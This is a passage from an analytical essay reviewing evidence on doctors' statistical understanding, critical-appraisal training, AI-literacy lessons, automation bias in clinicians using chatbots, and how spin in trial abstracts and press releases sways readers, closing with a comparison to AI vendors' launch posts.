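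Natural frequencies roughly doubled the share of right answers, but about as many people still confused the two figures. Confidence rose slightly whether people were right or wrong.

Clinicians did have some sense of their own ability, however. On other questions, about vaccine efficacy and P values, their typical confidence was 88 for right answers and 67 for wrong ones. Three-quarters of those who had mixed up the figures said they would look for help with such a problem in real life. The participants had agreed not to look anything up or ask a colleague, so the test measured what they could do alone, which is less than they could do at work.

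Doctors' general reports of their own understanding are a poorer guide to what they know. In one study in the review by Whiting and colleagues, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity and two related terms, but only one could define any of them in an interview. *Clinicians' Perceived Understanding of Biostatistical Results in the Medical Literature* (Ganasegeran, Ch'ng and colleagues, 2019) found that 74% of 201 clinicians at a Malaysian hospital said they understood the statistics in papers, but it did not test whether they did. Only 6% were completely confident that they could tell whether researchers had used the right method. In the Greek survey, residents with a master's degree or doctorate gave themselves higher ratings for familiarity with statistics than their colleagues gave themselves, but did not score significantly better.

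### Who took the tests

Friederichs and colleagues wrote to 785 general practitioners and got 84 complete replies (about 11%). They think, plausibly, that doctors confident with numbers were more likely to reply, in which case the true score would be below 24%. With so few replies, the 24% figure is weak evidence about German general practitioners as a whole.

Lakhlifi and colleagues recruited volunteers partly through social media and advertised the survey as a quiz. Six weeks after the quiz, they invited willing participants to solve one more problem, and 65 did. Of those 65, 43% had solved the original COVID-19 problem, compared with 15% of everyone who tried it. Testing only these keenest volunteers would have produced a score almost three times as high.

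The survey of American physicians had a higher response rate, 79%, but it drew on a panel of doctors who had already agreed to take part in online research and paid them $70 each. Everyone Petrova and colleagues approached in Lima took part, so refusals cannot explain why only 16% got the survival question right.

Other features of the tests lowered scores. The residents in Connecticut took their test in the first 25 minutes of a lunchtime lecture, with nothing at stake, and Windish and colleagues counted blank answers as wrong. In some of the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, up to 40% of participants did not answer the question, and it is unclear how many of them could have done so.

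In the Connecticut study, 90 of the 367 available residents did not complete the test. If all 90 had scored 72%, as the research-trained doctors did, the group's average would have risen from 41% to 49%.

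## What courses in critical appraisal achieve

The standard review of the evidence on critical appraisal courses is Cochrane's *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*. The reviewers screened 11,057 titles and abstracts for controlled studies of working health professionals and found three trials, with 272 participants in total. In two of the three, people who had taken the course knew more about appraisal afterwards than people who had not. None of the researchers checked whether participants went on to treat patients differently, or whether the patients did any better.

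The review is dated 2022, but the reviewers stopped searching for studies in June 2011. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which rates health research with poorer countries in mind, rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the gain in knowledge and very low for any effect on people's skill in appraising a study. The results on skill came from only 160 people in three trials, which measured it in different ways.

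### Half a day of teaching

One of the three trials tested a course that an employer could easily buy. *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals* (Taylor, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) evaluated a half-day workshop in which small groups practised by appraising a published review of research. The researchers invited 1,305 health staff in the south-west of England, but only 145 signed up, among them family doctors, hospital doctors, therapists and managers. The researchers randomly assigned 73 of them to the workshop and put the other 72 on a waiting list. Six months later, they asked everyone to answer a questionnaire and write a critique of a different review. Two of the researchers marked the critiques without knowing who had taken the course.

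| Outcome and scale | Workshop group | Waiting list | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of appraisal, −18 to 18 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Attitude to using evidence, 7 to 35 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 0.04 (−1.5 to 1.6) |
| Confidence in appraising, 6 to 30 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 (−0.5 to 3.3) |
| Critique: the study's methods, 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 (−0.8 to 1.9) |
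| Critique: the results, 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 (0.01 to 2.4) |
| Critique: relevance to practice, 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.4) |

Only the intervals for knowledge and for judging results exclude zero, and the second barely does. The interval for judging results no longer excluded zero when the researchers compared people by whether they had attended. People's ability to judge a study's methods, which is central to appraisal, did not clearly improve. People in the workshop group said they used the Cochrane Library more often, but their reading habits were otherwise much the same. Those who had attended, though, read only the abstract for 12 percentage points more of their articles. They may have learned to reject weak studies early, or they may have been reading less.

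Many participants never sent their answers back. In the workshop group, 44 of 73 returned the questionnaire and 21 returned the critique, compared with 61 and 43 of the 72 on the waiting list. If the keenest people replied, the scores make the workshop look more effective than it was. The workshop cost the health service about £250 a head, including £140 for the participants' own time. Taylor and colleagues concluded that their findings challenged the policy of paying for one-off courses.

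A trial in the United States found even less. Feldstein, Maenner and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence-based medicine training during residency*, randomly assigned 23 of 48 residents at the University of Wisconsin to a four-hour workshop. The residents turned patients' problems into questions, searched databases, checked articles for validity and calculated the size of effects. Both groups took a 25-question test before the workshop and again 6 and 18 months after it. At six months the workshop group had gained 1.9 points and the others 0.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 18 months the gap, adjusted for starting scores, was 0.07 points.

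The residents themselves thought the course had worked, rating it 4.5 out of 5 and their improvement in each skill at 4.4 or higher. Those ratings alone would have given a hospital no reason to change the workshop.

The null result has other possible explanations. The study had 48 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit, and residents who had attended may have taught colleagues on the same wards what they learned. Both groups improved, from an average of 14.5 to 17.6 out of 25 over two years. The Wisconsin residents took the same test each year, so they may have improved partly because they knew the questions, although the researchers collected every copy and gave no feedback.

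A more recent study in Iran had more favourable results. In *Critical Appraisal Skills Training to Undergraduate Medical Students*, Sasannia, Amini and colleagues (2022) gave 132 students recorded teaching followed by a half-day online workshop, and compared them a month later with 124 students who had received neither. The trained students scored 12.3 on knowledge and the others 9.2, a large difference. The paper also reports a medium effect size of 0.44 for appraisal skill. This means the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.44 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

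The effect size of 0.44 for skill does not match the paper's own table. The average skill scores were 33.95 and 33.4, a difference of 0.55, and the standard deviations were about 8 and 10. Dividing 0.55 by 9, the midpoint of the standard deviations, gives roughly 0.06, which is negligible. The same calculation reproduces the paper's effect sizes for knowledge, attitude and confidence, so either the skill averages or the 0.44 must be wrong. Without knowing which, a reader can conclude from this trial only that the students knew more and felt more confident a month later.

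### Longer courses and different methods

A half-day workshop may be too short. Feldstein and colleagues mention 16 practising clinicians who took the same 25-question test before and after a teaching fellowship that included evidence-based medicine. They gained 5.8 points on average, about three times as much as the residents in the four-hour workshop. Nobody compared them with untrained colleagues, and doctors who join such a fellowship are probably keener to learn than most.

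*What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?* (Young, Rohwer and colleagues, 2014) summarized 16 reviews covering 81 separate studies. Courses that combined several kinds of teaching, took place within clinical work and included an assessment had the best results, improving knowledge, skills and attitudes. Journal clubs, in which colleagues meet to discuss a paper, improved knowledge and reading habits but not skill in appraisal. Interactive online courses that guided working professionals through an appraisal improved both knowledge and skill. Most of the reviews were of middling quality or worse, and only four of the 16 scored eight or more on an 11-point checklist of sound methods.

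If the finding holds, the AI equivalent would be to teach a hospital's purchasing team with the vendor's documents while they are choosing a product, instead of sending them on a general course.

Howard, Diug and Ilic (2022), in *Methods of teaching evidence-based practice*, reviewed 21 randomised trials, most of them with medical students, and concluded that no method of teaching was better than the rest. This conflicts less with the earlier conclusion than it seems to, because many of the trials compared one form of teaching with another and had no untaught group. In Norway, for example, 175 medical students learned the same material either in five three-hour workshops with a tutor or from a CD, and did equally well. In Britain, a 40-minute lecture and a computer version of the same slides produced similar scores. Such results are useful to anyone who has to teach on a small budget, but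 they do not show how much either group learned.

Some of the trials did compare teaching with little or none. Portuguese nursing students who had 12 hours of classes and 6 hours of mentoring over 17 weeks improved more than students on the normal curriculum. American osteopathic students who had six hours of training in appraisal got higher exam marks than those who had none. But in another American study, third-year medical students who took a course of about six hours on finding and appraising evidence rated their skills no higher than students who had yet to take it. Howard and colleagues thought that the trials were too varied to combine into a single estimate and that many were poor.

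### Passing a test and appraising unprompted

Two well-known tests measure these skills. The Berlin questionnaire has 15 multiple-choice questions, most of them about interpreting studies and their numbers. The Fresno test is harder to mark and closer to real work. Test-takers read descriptions of patients, write a question that research could answer, say where they would look for a study, and explain how they would judge whether it is relevant and valid. Examiners score the written answers against a guide. Several of the trials that Howard and colleagues reviewed used one of these tests or an adapted version, and at least six used unvalidated questionnaires.

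Even a good test makes critical appraisal easier than it is at work. A question about how to judge a study's validity reminds test-takers that validity needs judging, and they have a quiet room, a fixed time and a reason to concentrate. A manager reading a vendor's launch post has to notice unprompted that something in it needs checking, and then decide that the check is worth an afternoon.

In the English workshop trial, participants got better at marking statements about research as true or false, but not clearly better at writing their own critique of a study's methods. Even the critique was prompted, since the researchers gave them an article and asked for their view of it.

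Behaviour at work is much harder to measure, and researchers seldom try. Nielsen, Løwe and colleagues (2024), in *Interventions, methods and outcome measures used in teaching evidence-based practice*, examined six reviews covering 39 studies, almost entirely of nursing students. The studies commonly measured knowledge, skills and attitudes, but rarely behaviour or benefit to patients. Nielsen and colleagues also cite an earlier overview of practising professionals, who rated their own knowledge and skills as moderate to high but did not apply them to the same degree. Young and colleagues likewise warn that most studies of changed behaviour rely on students' own reports.

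### Ten lessons in 244 African schools

The strongest evidence that people can learn to appraise claims comes from three Informed Health Choices trials with teenagers in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. The trials included 244 schools and 11,344 students. In each country, half the schools were chosen at random to teach the course. A teacher from each of these schools attended a two- or three-day training workshop, then taught ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas, such as that small studies can mislead and that a fair comparison needs similar groups. The other schools carried on as usual. All the students then took a test of 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each idea, and needed nine correct answers to pass.

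At the end of the term, 58% of the taught students passed, compared with 26% of the others. A year later, Chesire and colleagues report, the figures were 52.6% and 28.7%. Few students reached the higher standard of 14 right answers: 15.5% of the taught group and 2.4% of the others. The teachers learned more than their pupils. A year on, 93.5% of the teachers who had given the lessons passed, compared with 61.5% of teachers in the other schools.

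Results differed between countries. After a year, the pass rates in Rwanda were 50.5% and 19.5% (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*). In Kenya they were 53.2% and 32.2% (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*).

Some ideas were easier to learn than others. After a year, 61% of taught students correctly answered both questions on whether a new or technologically impressive treatment must be better, the lesson that most obviously applies to AI launch posts. Only 33% got both questions right on small studies, and 29% on whether to expect large, dramatic effects.

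The size of the benefit depends partly on the choice of test. The same team designed the lessons, wrote the test to measure what the lessons taught, and ran the trials. Students who had never encountered the nine ideas were bound to find the questions harder. However, the team drew its questions from an existing collection, checked them statistically, and asked two researchers from outside the trials to judge the certainty of the evidence. These researchers lowered their rating from high to moderate after the first year because 27% of the students had not taken the second test.

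Those missing students probably do not explain the result, because about as many were missing from each group. Even when the researchers made the least favourable assumption about who had dropped out, the taught students' average score was 11 percentage points higher, compared with 12 in the main analysis.

The team also tried to find out whether students used the lessons outside the classroom. They asked ten randomly chosen students from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week. Each student had to identify the action and its supposed effect, say what the claim was based on, and then judge whether that basis was reliable. Among students who reached the last step, 62% of the taught group judged the claim correctly, compared with 42% of the others.

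Most students failed at an earlier step, however. Of all the taught students who did this exercise, 23% identified and judged a claim correctly from start to finish, compared with 12% of the untaught students. Teaching therefore roughly doubled the success rate on real claims.

Better judgement also had little visible influence on what students decided to do. When asked why they would or would not follow the health advice, the two groups gave broadly similar reasons. Among students assessed on this point, 84% of those who were taught and 90% of those who were not gave personal experience as a reason, although the lessons had covered why it is a poor guide. Nobody had validated these questions, and the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

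The team also looked for harm, which is unusual in education research. About 18% of the taught students found the lessons stressful. Most said they had challenged a teacher, a parent or a friend because of what they had learned, and between 14% and 20% described doing so as a bad experience. Half of the teachers had seen students relying on unreliable claims that the lessons had used as bad examples. People taught to read AI benchmarks could likewise remember an inflated score and forget that it was shown as a bad example. The researchers asked these questions only in schools that had given the lessons, so they cannot say how much of the stress or conflict would have happened anyway.

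Chesire and colleagues think seven hours of teaching was probably too little. An earlier version for primary schools took about twelve hours and came with textbooks and exercise books, and the children scored higher a year later than just after the lessons. They may have done better because they had more practice, but the two programmes also differed in their pupils and content.

### Courses about AI

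Unlike people who teach appraisal, people who teach about AI usually want users to rely on a chatbot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of this ability as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Someone who accepts all of an accurate system's advice will usually do well without having this ability.

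A two-hour lesson can improve how teenagers use a chatbot, at least for a couple of days. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught French pupils aged 13 to 15 how language models work and why they make mistakes. The pupils practised improving prompts and checking the chatbot's answers. Two days later, the researchers compared them with pupils who had not had the lesson, as both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

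Pupils who had taken the lesson accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they did accept one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged its answers more accurately, and their final solutions were slightly better. Pupils' answers to questionnaires before the exercise, about their views of AI and their own thinking skills, did not reliably predict how they behaved.

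Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random. The school timetable determined which classes took the lesson, and 27 pupils who had attended were absent on the day of the problems. That left 76 taught pupils and 40 others, and the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The course also did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

Another approach is to tell people where a particular model goes wrong. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used software to search for the kinds of question a model often got wrong, and taught people not to use it for those. The training helped people classifying images with a recognition system, but not people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

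They first asked whether a model's mistakes form patterns worth teaching. A useful pattern needs high coverage, meaning it includes a good share of all the model's errors, and a high error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. They set the minimum ratio at 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five types of problem above this threshold, which accounted for 38% of its errors. OpenAI's later model GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11%. Teachable patterns existed, but the automatic search from the 2023 study was poor at finding them.

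Stringham and colleagues then changed the measure of success, asking people to predict whether the model would get a question right. The combined score of person and chatbot can hide what the person has learned, because someone may know that a chatbot will fail at a calculation and still be unable to do it themselves. By the new measure, the teaching worked. Predicting failure is also closer to what a buyer does when deciding which tasks to give a model. But such lessons go out of date quickly. Someone who had memorised the five weak spots of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have needed a new list for GPT-4o.

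### Doctors who trust a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which experience reduced this bias but didn't remove it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

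*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

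Doctors who saw only sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their reasoning, and those who saw the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Three of the six cases had no planted errors, so if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the chatbot was optional and about 70% of the doctors chose to use it.

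Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors. The trial could not show whether the training helped at all, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

A related trial also lacked an untrained comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 58 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken AI training. The researchers randomly chose which of them could use a language model. Those who could scored 71.4%, and those limited to conventional resources scored 42.6%. The paper concludes that this underlines a "critical need for AI education", but the trial didn't test the effect of education, since both groups had it. The model alone beat the doctors who were using it by 11.5 points. On these cases, a doctor who accepted every answer from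 the model would on average have outscored colleagues who combined its answers with their own judgement, which makes it hard to teach people when to disagree with it.

Medical students had similar trouble telling whether AI had improved their diagnoses, although they could tell that it had changed their minds. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 students who had not yet started work on the wards ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved overall, most among students who had done badly on their own. It rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and both groups reported more influence from AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same.

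### Vendors' claims about AI

No published trial appears to have taught people to appraise vendors' claims about AI models. Researchers have taught people to judge claims about treatments or answers from chatbots. In medicine, *Beyond the Black Box* comes closest. It describes a 30-minute workshop in which residents used language models, compared the answers and discussed how closely to check a recommendation depending on the risk to the patient. Residents can check such an answer against a guideline, but buyers have no similar reference for checking whether a benchmark score is sound.

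Checklists exist for appraising clinical studies of AI. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* surveys them and calls for ways to teach people how to appraise such studies. Even if taught well, these checklists would apply to only some purchases, because a general-purpose model usually comes with a launch post and a system card rather than a clinical study.

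There is some indirect reason to expect these skills to carry over to claims about AI. Students in the African trials said they had applied the lessons to decisions unrelated to health, and most of the ideas they learned would apply to AI products as well as to medicines. But these are self-reports, and most of the students could not complete the task when given real health claims.

A direct trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign purchasing staff to a course or to a waiting list, which would provide the untrained comparison group that the Pakistani trials lacked. Some months later, they could give both groups a realistic buying task that included a vendor's document with planted flaws, without mentioning the course or asking for a critique. They could then record which products people chose and which flaws they noticed.

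## How spin moves readers and who resists it

Medical researchers have already run experiments like the one just described, using reports of drug trials. They take a published summary that makes a disappointing trial sound successful, write a plain version, give each reader one of the two at random, and compare what the two groups believe. Unlike politicians, who usually plan their spin, scientists may slant a paper without consciously deciding to, according to Meta-Research Center's *A Brief Overview of Spin*.

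### How common spin is

Most researchers who count spin look at trials that failed on their primary outcome, meaning that chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. The people who ran such a trial have the most to gain from spin. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) collected 35 reports on the subject. Five of the counts covered the abstracts of failed randomised trials. The share of abstracts with spin ranged from 40% to 68%, with a median of about 60%.

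Good journals publish spin too. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, examined 93 failed heart trials from six leading journals and found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. In allergy and immunology, Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 35 of 66 abstracts. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a 2026 review of research on a blood cancer, found a lower rate, 25 of 71 trials. Spin also appears in reports of apparent successes. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found that about a third of the psychiatry articles that claimed a treatment worked overstated the case in the abstract's conclusion.

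Much of this spin is mild. Khan and colleagues graded the conclusions of their 93 abstracts and rated only five as high in spin, meaning that the trial's researchers had ignored the failed outcome, expressed no doubt and called for no further trials. Counting spin also takes judgement, and the two people who read the heart trials agreed on most cases but not all, so small differences between medical fields mean little.

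Chiu and colleagues sorted the practices into four groups:

- **Claims that the study's design cannot support.** Researchers treat a failure to find a difference as proof that two treatments are equally good, or write that a treatment "increases" something when they never assigned patients at random. Causal wording of this kind appeared in 53% of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies.
- **Advice that goes beyond the results.** In one sample of observational studies, 56% recommended a medical practice, and 86% of those did so without calling for a randomised trial first.
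- **Selective reporting.** In 43 reports of wound-care trials that named no clear primary outcome, 32 gave at least one non-significant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.
- **Flattering presentation.** Researchers describe a non-significant result as a "trend", or leave out side effects. One email among a drug company's internal documents asked how to make a comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

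Optimistic wording was the most common form in the myeloma trials, where researchers called disappointing results "encouraging".

Spin also reaches people who hear about a paper second-hand. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) compared 70 press releases with the trial reports behind them and found spin in 33 of the releases. When the conclusion of the paper's abstract had spin, 93% of the press releases did too, compared with 17% when it had none. Separate pairs of assessors then judged each treatment from either the full paper or the press release alone. Those with the paper thought the treatment beneficial in 54% of cases, and those with the press release in 79%. The press releases contained little to correct that impression, since only ten of the 70 mentioned the study's limitations and 29 described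 the main result without giving numbers.

### Spun and plain versions of the same study

Isabelle Boutron, an epidemiologist in Paris, and her colleagues tested whether spin sways expert readers. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), they chose 30 abstracts of failed cancer trials whose conclusions contained spin and rewrote each without it. They recruited 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed applications for French research grants. Each read one abstract and rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Those who read versions with spin rated the benefit 0.71 points higher on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

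The effect was modest, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. But these readers knew how trials work, and they rated the spun trials 0.59 points less rigorous than the plain ones. They were still more interested in reading the full articles on the spun trials, and the wording still raised their opinion of the drug.

Spin swayed patients much more. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) used 30 real news stories about drugs, ten for each of three kinds of research. In each trial, 300 members of a large online community for patients and carers each read one story, either with spin or rewritten without it, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

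| Research in the news story | Spun story | Rewritten story | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Readers of spun stories scored a drug tested only on animals or cells slightly higher than one tested in a randomised trial in patients. Boutron and colleagues suggest that spin swayed patients more than cancer specialists because patients had less experience of research, news stories contain more spin than abstracts, and abstracts at least give the design, sample size and size of the effect.

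When the researchers rewrote the stories, they removed slanted wording but also added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients. The trials therefore cannot show how much of the gap of about two points came from the warnings and how much from removing the slanted wording. The participants were also an unusual group, since only 900 of the 80,763 people invited rated a story, and most of those 900 were women over 50.

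Two smaller experiments looked at health workers. Khanpara and Prakash (2021) report in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* that most physiotherapists who read the original abstract of a failed trial did not spot its spin. Those who read a rewritten version had less confidence in the treatment, although the difference was moderate and the experiment used only one abstract.

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, wrote four abstracts for a fictional trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, Naranex did better by 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale. The P value was 0.06 in two abstracts, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.04 in the other two, just past it. One abstract in each pair had spin. In its title, they claimed that Naranex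 had improved patients' condition, and in its text they emphasized women and patients who took all their pills.

The 297 readers, mostly students, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Naranex was better. When the P value was 0.06, the median rating was 1 without spin and 6 with it. When the P value was 0.04, the median was 7 with or without spin. That is the top of the scale, so spin could not raise it. Readers of the abstracts without spin hardly judged the evidence better. P values of 0.06 and 0.04 are nearly the same evidence for the same effect, yet these readers' median rating was 1 for the first and 7 for the second.

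### Why Japanese doctors were not swayed

A larger trial, DOCTOR (short for "Do Overstated Conclusions Trick Our Readers?"), found no such effect. The researchers recruited 567 Japanese primary care physicians online in early 2017 and gave each an abstract with either its original, overstated conclusion or a corrected one. The two groups' ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by only 0.07 points out of ten (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42). However, the physicians rated the overstated conclusions almost one point less valid than the corrected ones.

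This trial changed much less of the text than the others did, because the Japanese researchers' two versions differed only in the conclusion. Where the original text had not properly reported the primary outcome, the researchers added it to the methods and results of both versions. Every physician could therefore see that the treatment had failed on its primary outcome and compare that with the conclusion. The patients in the news experiments were not shown such a result.

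Readers also need to be able to pick out the main result. Jankowski and colleagues' spun abstract reported the failed main result in full, including the P value of 0.06, but placed it between a triumphant title and two favorable subgroup results. Most readers accepted the favorable account. Together, the two trials suggest that an honest main result protects readers when the text around it is also plain. This is an inference, because the trials used different readers and questions, and nobody has varied only the position of the main result.

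The Japanese result also conflicts less with the French one than it seems to, because spin could have had the same small effect on both groups. The interval for the cancer specialists began at 0.07, and the interval for the Japanese physicians included effects of a few tenths of a point. The Japanese volunteers may also have been better readers than their colleagues, since only 11% of the 7,040 physicians invited opened the survey and the researchers excluded anyone who named no source of information about recent trials.

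### Spotting spin and distrusting everything

In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) went back to the trial's data to find out which of the Japanese physicians were better at catching overstatement. They counted a physician as right if they scored the validity of an overstated conclusion below five out of ten, or that of a sound conclusion at five or more. Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 159 were right.

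Tsujimoto and colleagues reported their comparisons as odds ratios, adjusted for other differences between the physicians, such as years since graduation. The odds of being right are the number of people who were right divided by the number who were wrong. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means that the groups did equally well.

Physicians who had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine did no better than those who had not (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.54 to 1.60). The interval is wide enough to include a real benefit or a real harm. The physicians also chose whether to attend, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a trial would be. Still, the result is consistent with the small gains from half-day courses in England and Wisconsin.

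Having led clinical research made a much larger difference, with an odds ratio of 2.97 (1.65 to 5.34). These physicians seemed to have learned from research what the workshops had not taught. But on sound abstracts their odds ratio was 0.58, so they were more likely than other physicians to reject a conclusion that the results supported.

| Physicians | Marked down an overstated conclusion | Marked down a sound conclusion |
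|---|---|---|
| Had led clinical research | 67% (71 of 106) | 50% (47 of 94) |
| Had not led clinical research | 49% (88 of 180) | 37% to 40% |

The last cell is a range because the paper's count and percentage don't match. The research leaders were 18 percentage points more likely than the other physicians to catch an overstatement, but also 10 to 13 points more likely to reject a sound conclusion. More than half of their advantage therefore came from generally giving lower marks. Across both kinds of abstract, they were right 59% of the time, compared with about 55% for the other physicians.

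Discernment is the ability to tell good claims from bad ones, measured here by the gap between a reader's ratings of the two. Distrust lowers both ratings. A reader who rejected every abstract in the trial would catch every overstatement but learn nothing about any treatment. The research leaders had somewhat more discernment than their colleagues, with a gap of 17 points compared with 9 to 12, and considerably more distrust.

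Age had a different effect. For each extra ten years since graduation, physicians' odds of catching an overstatement fell by about a third, while their performance on sound abstracts stayed the same. Tsujimoto and colleagues note that Japanese medical schools began to require teaching in evidence-based medicine in the 2000s, so younger physicians may have had training that older ones missed. But older and younger physicians also differed in many other ways, and the study can't show which differences mattered.

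Researchers elsewhere have also found distrust among readers with scientific experience. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent 395 Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an imaginary antipsychotic drug. Psychiatrists with a doctorate or current research work rated the trial 0.6 points less credible on a ten-point scale than the others did. The psychiatrists as a group also found the trial less credible when the new drug beat an established one (4.3) than when it did not (5.1), although the methods and their flaws were the same. They may have known that journals publish too many positive results. That is a good reason to be cautious about the literature as a whole, but it is little help in judging whether any one positive trial is sound.

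If teachers of a course on AI claims test students only on misleading launch posts, they will reward those who distrust everything. A fair test would also include honest documents and deduct marks for rejecting them. A purchasing manager who disbelieves every benchmark still has to choose a product, and may end up choosing by price, reputation or the salesperson's manner.

### Telling readers who paid

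One simple remedy is to tell readers who paid for a study and let them adjust how much they trust it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 269 American internists. According to NEJM Clinician, each internist read abstracts about three imaginary drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether its abstract mentioned no funder, the National Institutes of Health (a public body), or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

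The internists recognised good methods and trusted the better trials more, which is a skill that courses try to teach. They also trusted company-funded trials less, however good their methods were. According to Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, this worried the researchers because they thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funder.

Two other trials found little or no effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners an abstract from one of 75 real company-funded drug trials. One version mentioned no funding, one named the company, and one also listed the authors' ties to it. Naming the company changed the doctors' average confidence by 0.2 points out of ten, and listing the ties as well lowered it by 0.4. Both differences could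 easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect only a large effect, and the confidence interval for the fullest disclosure extended to a drop of 1.3 points.

Disclosure made no difference to the Dutch psychiatrists either. Asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, they agreed, with an average rating of 8.0 out of 10, but they had not applied that belief to the abstract they read. The American internists each read three abstracts, often with different funders, while the French and Dutch doctors each read one. Seeing the funders side by side may have prompted the Americans to think about them, though the trials of these doctors also differed in other ways.

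Noticing who funded a study does not help readers much in spotting spin. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found that company-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to contain spin as others, a difference that chance could explain. Khan and colleagues found no link with funding in the heart trials, and Yavchitz and colleagues found none in press releases. Academic researchers also want their treatments to work. Company-funded trials do report favourable conclusions more often, as Buffel du Vaure and colleagues note, so readers have some reason to be cautious about them, but more because of which results companies obtain and publish than because of how they word them.

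Journals have tried to remove spin before it reaches readers. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* reports a randomised trial in which an editorial intervention aimed at the conclusions of abstracts had no significant effect.

### Spin in AI announcements

An AI company's launch post resembles a medical press release in that an interested party writes it for people who mostly will not read the longer document behind it. Spin is harder to identify in a launch post, at least partly because AI vendors seldom say beforehand which benchmark will decide whether a new model is a success. Researchers can call the summary of a drug trial spun because the trial named its primary outcome in advance, and anyone can check whether the treatment met it. When Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was the best available model on nearly all the benchmarks it had tried, outsiders could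 not tell whether the model had missed its main target, because Anthropic had not set one in advance.

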